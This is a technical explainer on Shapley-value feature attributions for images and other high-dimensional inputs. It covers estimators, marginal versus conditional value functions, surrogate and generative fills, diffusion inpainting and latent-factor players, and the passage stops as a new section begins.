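# Shapley-value attributions for images and other high-dimensional inputs

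## Shapley values and why many features make them costly

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a rule from game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort among its contributors. Machine-learning researchers later used it to explain individual predictions by treating a model's inputs as the contributors and its output as the result to divide. For a model with a dozen inputs, a laptop can compute the shares exactly. An image has thousands or tens of thousands of inputs, and most methods that can handle that many change some part of the calculation.

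A feature is one component of a model's input, such as a patient's age, a word in a review or a pixel. A feature attribution gives every feature a number for its part in the output. The attributions discussed here are local, which means they explain a single prediction on a single input. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, call that input the explicand. Attribution is easy for a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$, because feature $i$ contributes exactly $\beta_i x_i$ to the sum. But this compares $x_i$ with zero, and someone has to decide that zero is the right comparison. A neural network's output doesn't split into one term per feature in this way.

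Scoring each feature on its own doesn't work either, because a feature's contribution can depend on which other features are present. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a film review that reads "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" matters a good deal to the verdict, but it is neither praise nor complaint by itself, so seeing it alone wouldn't help a model predict the verdict.

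### The formula and its axioms

Shapley's framework accounts for this dependence by considering every possible set of companions. A game consists of a set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ and a value function $v$, which assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players, called a coalition. In economics, $v(S)$ might be a firm's profit on a day when only the employees in $S$ turn up. For a model, the players are features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present.

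The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the difference that $i$ makes by joining, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The Shapley value of $i$ is a weighted average of these differences over all coalitions that lack $i$:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

A second form is easier to picture. Line the players up in some order $\pi$, let them join one by one, and write $\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi)$ for those who come before $i$. Then

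$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi))\bigr].$$

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, starts from the value as the expected difference a player makes on arrival when all orders are equally likely. This agrees with the weighted sum over subsets $S$ because $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ orderings put the members of $S$ before $i$ and everyone else after.

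The Shapley weights give each coalition size the same total weight, $1/n$, however many coalitions have that size. In a game with 784 pixels as players, the 783 coalitions that contain one other pixel together get the same weight as the roughly $10^{234}$ coalitions that contain 392 other pixels.

Why this average and no other? The usual answer is a set of four axioms.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
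- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ containing neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
- Dummy: a player who never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: for two games $v$ and $w$ on the same players, $\phi_i(av + bw) = a\,\phi_i(v) + b\,\phi_i(w)$.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, describes a result by Peyton Young that also singles out the Shapley value, but replaces additivity (the sum part of linearity) and the dummy axiom with the single condition that a player's value depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on Young's result to argue that attributions which add up to a model's output should be Shapley values. They called these attributions SHAP,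 and the name is still used.

### A game with three patches

Suppose a classifier looks at a picture of a bird in three patches. Patch 1 shows the head, and patches 2 and 3 show a wing each. The classifier outputs 1, for "bird", if the head is present along with at least one wing, and 0 otherwise. So $v(S) = 1$ if $S$ contains patch 1 and at least one of patches 2 and 3, and $v(S) = 0$ for every other coalition. With three players there are six orderings:

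| Ordering | Patch 1 adds | Patch 2 adds | Patch 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The Shapley values are therefore (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). This game is mathematically the same as one Shapley analysed, a market in which a pair of gloves is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and two right ones, the owner of the left glove gets .667 and the others get .167 each.

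Simpler scores do worse here. Showing the classifier one patch at a time gives all three patches a score of zero. Removing one patch at a time from the full picture gives scores of (1, 0, 0). The wings score zero because either can replace the other, so they look irrelevant even though the classifier no longer detects a bird when both are removed.

The same game has another description, which turns out to be useful when $n$ is large. An interaction, or Möbius coefficient, is the part of the output that a set of players produces jointly and that none of its subsets accounts for:

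$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T).$$

For the bird, $m(\{1,2\}) = 1$ and $m(\{1,3\}) = 1$, since the head with either wing is enough. For the full picture, these sum to 2, one more than the classifier's output, so $m(\{1,2,3\}) = -1$. This term is negative because the second wing is redundant. All other interactions are zero.

Splitting each interaction equally among its members gives patch 1 $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$ and each wing $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$, the same values as before. In general $\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T)/|T|$, which follows from the axioms. In a game that is worth 1 when all of $T$ is present and 0 otherwise, players outside $T$ are dummies and get nothing. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable and get equal amounts, and efficiency fixes the total at 1, so each gets $1/|T|$. Muschalik,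 Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* that the interactions are a basis for all games, so any game is a weighted sum of these simple ones. Linearity then extends the formula to every game. A game with $n$ players can have $2^n - 1$ nonzero interactions, so in general this form saves no work, but it saves a great deal if there is reason to believe that nearly all of them are zero.

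### Three meanings of "absent"

In the bird game, we specified what the classifier does when a patch is missing. A real network built for 784 pixel values always needs 784 numbers, so missing features have to be replaced with other values. The notation $(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ denotes an input that takes the features in $S$ from the explicand $x$ and the rest from some other input $x'$. Three value functions are commonly used.

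$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The baseline value function replaces the absent features with those of one fixed input $b$, such as a black or average image. The marginal value function replaces them with those of a random data point, regardless of the present features, and averages the outputs. The conditional value function also averages, but only over replacements that are likely given the present features. The marginal value function is the average of the baseline value functions that use each data point as $b$, so by linearity its Shapley values are the average of theirs.

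A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a dataset has two binary features that are always equal, both 1 half the time and both 0 otherwise. The model $f(x) = x_1$ ignores the second feature, and we want to explain its output for the input (1, 1).

| Value function | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, $b = (0,0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
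| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 0) |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |

All three rows satisfy all four axioms. The axioms constrain the game, and Chen and colleagues stress in their survey that they should not be read as guarantees about the model. Feature 2 is a dummy in the first two games but not in the third, where knowing that $x_2 = 1$ determines $x_1$. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a feature the model never uses should get credit because it carries information about another feature.

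Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation and then approximated it. If the features are independent, the conditional expectation equals the marginal one. If the model is also linear, the marginal expectation equals the model's output at a baseline of average feature values. Neither assumption is plausible for a neural network applied to photographs. Baseline filling is still the prevalent method in high dimensions, according to Muschalik and colleagues, where estimating the feature distribution is infeasible.

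### Two ways to estimate the values

Whatever the value function, the exact formula needs $v$ for all $2^n$ coalitions. Two procedures get by with a sample of them.

Permutation sampling follows the ordering form directly. For the marginal value function it goes like this:

1. Draw a random ordering of the features and a random data point $x'$.
2. Start from $x'$ and change its features to the explicand's values one at a time, in that order, running the model after each change.
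3. Credit each feature with the change in output that followed its arrival.
4. Repeat with new orderings and data points, and average the credits.

One pass takes $n + 1$ model calls (evaluations of the explained model on one input) and yields one marginal contribution for every feature. The credits within a pass add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ because the intermediate outputs cancel. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives pseudocode for an alternative that handles each feature separately. It draws an ordering and a data point, builds two inputs that differ only in feature $i$, and takes the difference in output. This takes two calls per marginal contribution, roughly double, but lets the user draw more samples for the features whose contributions vary most. With either method, the estimate is right on average but wrong in any particular run. For example, a single ordering of the bird's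 patches might give (0, 1, 0). The difference between an estimate and the quantity being estimated is sampling error, and more samples reduce it.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the SHAP paper, turns the calculation into a regression. The idea is to approximate the game by an additive one, in which each present player simply adds a fixed amount $\phi_i$ to a starting value $\phi_0$, and to choose the amounts that minimise

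$$\sum_{0 < |S| < n} w(S)\Bigl(\phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The weight $w$ is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit must be exact there. This gives two constraints, $\phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$ and $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i = v(N)$. With exactly these weights and all coalitions in the sum, the best-fitting amounts $\phi_i$ are the Shapley values.

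In the bird example, which has three players, the six coalitions between empty and full all have weight 1/3. Among attributions that add up to 1, the Shapley values (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) give the smallest sum of squared errors, which is 2/3 before weighting. For the remove-one scores (1, 0, 0), the same sum is 1, because they fit five of the six coalitions exactly but are off by 1 for the head alone.

In practice, a program draws coalitions with probability proportional to $w(S)$, runs the model on each, and solves the regression on that sample. The sample always includes the empty and full coalitions, as in the R and Python package that *shapr* (2025) documents. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, also evaluate the complement of each coalition drawn, meaning the coalition of all the players left out. This takes little extra computation and makes the estimates noticeably less variable.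 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP's correctness still depends on the choice of value function, and by default the method inherits the independence assumption.

The survey by Chen and colleagues compared the estimators on three tabular datasets, all with far fewer features than an image has. KernelSHAP with complements converged fastest on the datasets with 10 and 79 features. On the dataset with 280, methods that treat each feature separately converged faster, probably because they can stop sampling features whose contributions have settled.

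### What goes wrong with thousands of pixels

Muschalik and colleagues estimate that exact calculation takes about a million model calls for 20 features and a billion for a molecule with 30 atoms. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are only 28 by 28 pixels, but treating each pixel as a player gives $2^{784}$ coalitions, a number with 237 digits. For a 224 by 224 image, a common size for photo classifiers, there are 50,176 pixels and the number of coalitions has 15,105 digits. Computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general (*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, 2021), so a fast exact method for arbitrary games is unlikely.

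Sampling avoids the enumeration, but the number of model calls still grows with the number of pixels. One pass of permutation sampling through the larger image takes 50,177 model calls and gives each pixel a single marginal contribution. KernelSHAP needs about as many coalitions as there are pixels before its regression has a unique solution. Each pixel's share is also small on average. If the output is a probability, the 784 shares of an MNIST image add up to at most 1, an average of no more than 0.0013 per pixel, while a single marginal contribution can be as large as 1. Estimating such small shares from samples that can vary this much may take a great many passes, and error bounds are needed to work out how many.

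Even with unlimited computing power, an exact Shapley value would average in the model's outputs on images unlike anything in its training data. Real images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, called the data manifold, and the images built from most coalitions lie far from it. In a pass of permutation sampling, four-fifths of the inputs have between a tenth and nine-tenths of their pixels replaced. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows five such splices of an MNIST digit with random other digits and calls the result a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem", since nothing in training determined what the model should do with them. Replacing pixels with black also causes problems. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which scores pixels by random masking but doesn't use Shapley values, warns that masking pixels independently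 can act like an adversarial attack, with slight changes in the pixels causing large changes in the output.

Attributions for individual pixels are also hard for people to interpret. Frye and colleagues count unintelligible explanations among the faults of off-manifold values, which would make the problem partly a result of bad inputs. But a single pixel has no meaning of its own, so even a correct statement that pixel 20,417 contributed 0.00002 to "goldfish" tells a person almost nothing. At best the scores form a heat map, and the person guesses what the bright areas have in common. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that there is no ground truth to compare the map with either, so researchers often fall back on two automatic tests that Petsiuk and colleagues popularised. Both take features in order of attribution, highest first. A deletion curve tracks the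 model's output as a program removes the features, and a steep early fall counts in the attribution's favour. An insertion curve tracks the output as the program adds the features to a blank or blurred image, and a steep early rise counts in the attribution's favour.

A method can remove one of these obstacles and leave the others. A generative model that fills the gaps with plausible pixels gives the classifier reasonable inputs but doesn't reduce the number of coalitions. A faster sampler reduces only the computation. Dividing the image into 14 regions helps with two of the obstacles, since there are only $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ coalitions and a person can take in 14 scores, but a photograph with seven regions greyed out is still an unusual input for a classifier.

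Grouping patches into regions also changes the game being played. If patches 1 and 2 of the bird are merged into one player, the merged patch suffices for "bird" by itself and patch 3 never adds anything, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0. In the original game, the same two areas had 5/6 and 1/6. Both sets of values are exact for their own game. The difference between them is structural bias, the gap between what a method computes and the original Shapley value, and drawing more samples does not reduce it.

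## Absent pixels and the data manifold

Neighbouring pixels in a real MNIST digit mostly match, because ink and paper both come in continuous stretches. If we combine a 3 and a 7 by picking each pixel from one or the other at random, neighbouring pixels come from different digits half the time, so the image breaks up into speckle wherever the 3 and the 7 disagree. Real handwritten digits don't look like this, but the marginal value function averages the classifier's outputs on images made this way.

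The conditional value function keeps the images realistic by replacing absent pixels only with values that are plausible given the visible ones. This requires learning which values are plausible for every possible set of visible pixels, and the resulting attributions can credit pixels that the model ignores.

### Models that agree on all real data

The case that Frye and colleagues make for conditional values goes further than a complaint about bad inputs. It has four premises.

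1. A small number $d$ of latent variables generates the $n$ features of the data: $x_i = g_i(z_1, \dots, z_d; \epsilon_i)$, where $\epsilon_i$ is noise. For a handwritten digit, the latent variables might include slant and stroke width.
2. When the noise is small, a data point can move in only $d$ directions and still look like data. Real data therefore satisfy $n - d$ constraints, $\Psi_k(x) = 0$.
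3. Adding a constraint to one of a model's inputs changes the model's formula but not its output on real data, because the added term is zero there.
4. Spliced inputs break the constraints, so on them the added term does change the output.

Two models that agree on all real data can therefore receive different marginal attributions. Their conditional attributions must be the same, because the conditional value function evaluates the models only on such data.

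The smallest case has two pixels that always match, both 1 half the time and both −1 otherwise. There is one latent variable and one constraint, $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. Here are three models that agree on all such data, with their attributions for the input (1, 1):

| Model | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | (11, −10) | (1/2, 1/2) |

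Nothing in the data favours one of these models over the others, so training could end at any of them.

A developer could also exploit this freedom on purpose. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then fine-tuned it with a penalty on any change in output when only the recorded sex changes. The two networks made identical predictions on 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the dataset, the marginal value for sex dropped to zero in the fine-tuned network, while the conditional values of the two networks stayed similar. The fine-tuned network could apparently rely on other columns that carry information about sex.

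A synthetic test with a known right answer supports the same conclusion. Each dataset had 10,000 points with 20 features, and a hidden binary variable set all 20 features near 0 or all near 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were at the opposite level from the rest. An off-the-shelf outlier detector separated the outliers from the other points perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features received the five largest Shapley values. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The error rate for conditional explanations was far lower at every noise level.

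Splicing a point near 0 with a point near 1 produces features at both levels, like those of an outlier, so the detector flags coalitions of ordinary features as anomalous. The marginal values correctly describe how the detector responds to such splices, but they don't show what is odd about the point being explained.

### Learning to fill the gaps

With ten binary features, a program can estimate the conditional distribution from the data points that match the visible features. Images almost never have such matches, so Frye and colleagues offer two ways to learn the conditional value function, only one of which generates the missing pixels.

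The generative method starts from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and rebuild the data. An encoder $q(z \mid x)$ turns an image into a distribution over a short vector $z$ of latent features, and a decoder $p(x \mid z)$ turns $z$ back into an image. The method adds a masked encoder, $r(z \mid x_S)$, which receives only the pixels in $S$, with −1 in place of the others, and learns to predict the full encoder's output for the whole image. To estimate $v(S)$, the method feeds the pixels in $S$ to the masked encoder, draws a $z$ from the resulting distribution, decodes it into an image, runs the classifier on that image, and averages the classifier's outputs over many draws.

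Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x \mid z)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z \mid x_S)\bigr) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, so the second term pulls the two encoders together. These two terms alone form a lower bound on the log-probability that the system assigns to the real image given its visible pixels. The last term, with adjustable weight $\beta$, keeps the latent space smooth by keeping the encoder close to a fixed distribution $p(z)$, such as a standard normal.

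The supervised method trains a second network, the surrogate $g(x_S)$, to predict the classifier's output from a masked image. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\bigl|f(x) - g(x_S)\bigr|^2,$$

where $x$ is a real image and $S$ a coalition drawn with the Shapley weights. It may seem surprising that this produces the conditional value function, since nobody ever fills in a pixel. But many different images share the same visible pixels $x_S$, and the surrogate has to give one answer, $c$, for all of them. Its expected squared error on those images splits into two parts:

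$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - c)^2 \mid x_S\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(x) \mid x_S\bigr) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_S] - c\bigr)^2.$$

The surrogate does not affect the first part. The second part is zero exactly when $c = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_S]$, the conditional value function. The classifier itself receives only complete, real images.

The same squared error, measured on held-out data, also serves as a score for any estimate of the value function. Frye and colleagues report these errors:

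| Dataset | Spliced | Generative | Supervised | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use (10 binary features) | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The error cannot reach zero, because the visible features don't fully determine the output. The relevant measure is the excess over the lowest possible error, which equals the mean squared distance from the conditional value function. On MNIST the lowest possible error is at most about 0.0121, since the surrogate achieves that. The excess for splicing is therefore at least 0.0327, so the marginal value function typically differs from the conditional one by at least 0.18 in predicted probability. The generative method typically differs by at least 0.12, so it is a fairly rough approximation.

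The supervised method also takes less computation, because it returns $v(S)$ in a single evaluation, whereas the generative method has to average over sampled images. In these experiments the supervised method needed roughly ten times fewer model evaluations for the same precision. However, a surrogate explains only the classifier it was trained on, while one generator can be used for every classifier trained on the same data. *FW-Shapley* (2025) still trains a surrogate of this sort, with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ in place of the squared error, and its optimum is again an average over the conditional distribution.

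Both methods have been criticised. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, trained the masked autoencoder on small colour photographs and found that it alters pixels it is supposed to keep. It changed a bird's colour and a dog's ear, although both were visible. The objective does not force the decoded image to agree with $x_S$, so the classifier may receive an image that differs from the original even in the visible pixels.

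Yeh and colleagues object to how the surrogate behaves on finite data. On a finite training set, the surrogate with the lowest possible error memorises the data. For each masked image, it returns the average output over the training images that match the visible pixels exactly. If every feature value is unique to one image, a single visible feature identifies the image, and all features get the same Shapley value. Yeh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and a third, independent feature that the model ignores. Even with 100,000 data points, a nearest-neighbour surrogate gave the third feature more credit than the other two. However, a nearest-neighbour regressor memorises by design. The errors in the table come from held-out data, so the neural surrogates there must have learned something more general.

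### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The first row of the two-pixel table also illustrates the main objection to conditional values. The model $x_1$ does not depend on pixel 2, yet the conditional values give that pixel half the credit. The marginal values, (1, 0), seem to describe this model correctly.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then computed attributions for these features and for body mass index, which the model had never received. The marginal Shapley value of body mass index was zero, but its conditional value was not, because body mass index is correlated with features the model uses.

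Chen and colleagues answer the question in their title by saying that it depends on the application, and they support each side with an experiment. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from marginal values. For gene expression in leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. Neither result is very surprising, because the marginal value function describes exactly the operation of setting one feature to its average while holding the others fixed, and searching for causes among correlated genes requires a method that can give credit to a gene even when the model uses a correlated one instead. They still think that being true to the model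 is the better choice for most uses of explainable AI.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" for correlated features because it turns correlation into a causal effect that doesn't exist. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal values for almost every purpose, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional ones in risk management, where strongly correlated features can otherwise receive implausibly large attributions. The field hasn't converged since. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most widely used SHAP software uses the marginal value function, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional one as standard.

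Defenders of conditional values can reply that "the feature the model uses" is less well defined than it sounds. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree on every real input, and the census network that had supposedly stopped using sex still made nearly the same predictions. According to Frye and colleagues, conditional values track the information in a feature. They show that if a classifier's predictions match the true probabilities, its conditional value function becomes $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given the visible features, which no longer depends on the classifier. On the drug-use data, they retrained a model for each of the $2^{10}$ subsets of features and used the accuracies as the values of a game. The Shapley values of this game agreed with the conditional values of the original model.

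Conditional Shapley values suit a biologist studying the data better than an auditor who wants to know how a particular classifier works, because any other good classifier would give the same answer. The auditor may also care about unrealistic inputs. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) points out that once a model is in use, regulators may want to know how it behaves on hypothetical cases off the manifold. It recommends marginal values for explaining a model and conditional values for explaining the system the model belongs to. For images, the auditor's position seems strongest when the hypothetical input could actually occur, such as a road sign with a sticker on it. It is hard to think of anyone who needs to know how a classifier responds to random speckle.

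### Weighting the output by plausibility

Yeh and colleagues try to avoid choosing. Their method, Joint Baseline Shapley or JBshap, fills absent pixels with a fixed baseline $b$ but multiplies the model's output by the density of the resulting image:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

An implausible image has a density near zero, so the classifier's output on it has little effect on the value function. This formula follows from a set of axioms for value functions, the most distinctive of which is a robustness condition. If two models satisfy $|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\,p(x) \le \epsilon$ for every input, their value functions may differ by at most a constant times $\epsilon$. JBshap meets this condition with a constant of 1, which follows directly from its definition. Neither the baseline nor the conditional value function meets it. Conditioning divides by the density of the visible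 pixels, so when those pixels are unusual, changing the model in a low-density region can change the average a great deal.

They checked this with their own version of the census experiment. They fine-tuned a model biased by sex to reverse the effect off the manifold while keeping over 99% of its test predictions unchanged. The baseline and marginal values for sex changed drastically, the conditional values fell by more than half, and JBshap changed only slightly. For the supervised method, they attacked the surrogate. The tampered surrogate had almost the same validation error as the untampered one (0.0277 against 0.0278), so a low error doesn't prove that nobody has interfered with the attributions.

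One way to compute $p$ is to train a second classifier to tell real images from masked ones. The ratio of its two output probabilities is proportional to the density. For a network trained on 50 ImageNet classes, training this classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 for a surrogate. Computing the Shapley values then took about 1,800 seconds per image on one graphics card for JBshap, the baseline method and the surrogate alike, even with only ten passes of permutation sampling.

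The deletion results on 50 ImageNet images show what JBshap gives up. For a deletion curve, a smaller area is better.

| Area under the deletion curve of | JBshap | Baseline | Supervised conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output times density, $f \cdot p$ | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.348 |
| Output alone, $f$ | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.556 |

JBshap is better than the plain baseline method at dividing up $f(x)p(x) - f(b)p(b)$, but the baseline method is better at explaining the model's output. JBshap's robustness is real, but it comes from attributing the product of output and density, which most people haven't asked about, instead of the output alone. If a classifier outputs 1 for every image, no pixel affects its output, but JBshap still gives credit to the pixels that make the image look realistic.

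### Diffusion models as a source of pixels

The 2020 autoencoder was a weak image generator by current standards. Diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, are much better at inpainting (filling a hole in a picture to match its surroundings).

The most convincing use of inpainting with Shapley values is in *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2026), which studies a network that predicts lung cancer risk from a CT scan. The players are the nodules in the patient's lungs. A diffusion model replaces each nodule with healthy tissue, and a program then assembles every combination of original and removed nodules. With $N$ nodules this takes $N$ inpainting runs and $2^N$ calls to Sybil, so a scan with five nodules needs five runs and 32 calls. Two radiologists tried to tell real from synthetic tissue in 40 small blocks, half of them synthetic. Their accuracy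 was 57%, not significantly better than guessing.

This is a baseline game whose baseline is the patient's own scan with the nodules removed. It avoids much of the marginal-versus-conditional dispute, since a nodule that doesn't affect Sybil's output gets zero attribution and the inputs still look real. This works because nodules are separate objects and a lung with any subset of them is believable, but an image with an arbitrary subset of its pixels removed may not look real.

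In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain classifiers that take an image and a text, treating these two inputs as the players. They use diffusion models for images and for text to search for a nearby pair that changes the prediction, and this pair serves as the baseline. The two mixed coalitions pair the original image with the new text and the new image with the original text, and the classifier receives them without further changes. The image and text in a mixed pair may each be realistic but make no sense together, which is the same splicing problem with only two players.

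A generative fill can also put back the evidence that was removed. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the snowy background is removed and a generative model fills the hole, it generates more snow. The classifier still has the evidence it relies on, so the background seems not to matter. The paper is concerned with deletion tests, but the problem also affects Shapley values. Suppose the dog and the background are the players, the classifier uses only the background, and the fill always restores the snow when the dog is visible. Then each player gets half the credit, as in the two-pixel example. A better inpainting model makes this more likely.

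Picard and colleagues compared 11 ways of replacing pixels and found that the methods that removed more information also produced stranger images. They propose taking the replacement pixels from a single image, optimised so that the classifier's last layer receives all zeros. This did better on both counts than the existing fills. Because the replacement image depends on the model and not on the picture being explained, it cannot restore removed content such as snow.

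Realistic fills can be unstable too. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to erase harbour seals from drone photographs and check whether a seal detector still reported them. The detector correctly reported no seal in 36 of 44 images. When they replaced seals with boats instead, two similar-looking boats could give opposite results, with no detection for one and a detection at 0.45 confidence for the other. This variation would add noise to a Shapley estimate that used one fill per coalition, and averaging several fills multiplies the computation.

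*MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) measures how much the quality of the fill matters, using synthetic motion data for which the exact marginal and conditional values are computable. Each method's score is one minus its correlation with the exact values of its own game, so 0 is perfect. On simulated skeletons divided into four time windows, an autoencoder scored 0.16, a more modern flow-matching generator 0.38, and copying values from other sequences 0.41, so a newer generator is not always more accurate. With 68 players, each one joint in one time window, the autoencoder's advantage over copying disappeared.

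The choice of players made a bigger difference. On skeletons with a periodic gait, where every time window carries the same information, the autoencoder's error was 0.87 with time windows as the players and 0.22 with joints. These experiments didn't include images, and they ran the classifier once on the average of several fills, which for photographs would be a blur. They do confirm that a method's error depends on which value function it is graded against. A method that computed the marginal values exactly had an error of 0.00 against the marginal truth and 0.25 against the conditional one. The MNIST errors reported earlier measure distance from the conditional value function, so they too would penalise an exact marginal method.

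### The players are still pixels

None of these methods reduces the number of coalitions. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 players however the absent pixels are filled, and inpainting adds a generated fill to the model call for each coalition. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a rate of 50,000 Stable Diffusion images in five days on one data-centre graphics card. At that rate, a single pass of permutation sampling would take about five days and yield one marginal contribution per pixel. They expect faster generators to cut the time by orders of magnitude, which would bring a pass down to about an hour. But the on-manifold MNIST maps of Frye and colleagues used 16,000 samples per pixel, around 12.5 million for a digit, and were feasible only because the surrogate needs no fills.

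Inpainting models are also badly suited to the coalitions in the Shapley formula, where the missing pixels are scattered across the image. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) found that Stable Diffusion handles isolated pixels poorly and switched to patches of 16 by 16 pixels, of which a 224 by 224 image has 196. This may be why recent work on image classifiers, such as *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), still fills absent pixels with a fixed baseline.

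*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) replaces coalitions with a path of intermediate images. A learned flow transforms a reference image into the explicand along this path, and the method adds up the model's gradients at each step. This gives an Aumann–Shapley value, a relative of the Shapley value for quantities that vary continuously. The amount of computation depends on the number of steps rather than the number of subsets, but the attributions no longer describe what the model would do if some pixels were missing.

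The other option is to use fewer players, and the latent variables in the generative method could serve as those players. The autoencoder that Frye and colleagues trained on MNIST summarises each digit in 16 latent numbers, but they used it in a game whose players are the 784 pixels.

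## Latent factors as the players

*Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* (de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020) makes latent features like these the players. Sixteen players form only 65,536 coalitions, and a reader can make sense of a score for stroke thickness. The classifier accepts only pixels, so each coalition of latent features must first be decoded into an image. The attributions describe the classifier's behaviour on these decoded images, which may differ from its behaviour on the original.

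### Splicing codes instead of images

The method needs an encoder $z(x)$ and a decoder $\tilde x(z)$, such as those of an autoencoder. The value of a coalition $S$ of latent features comes from five steps:

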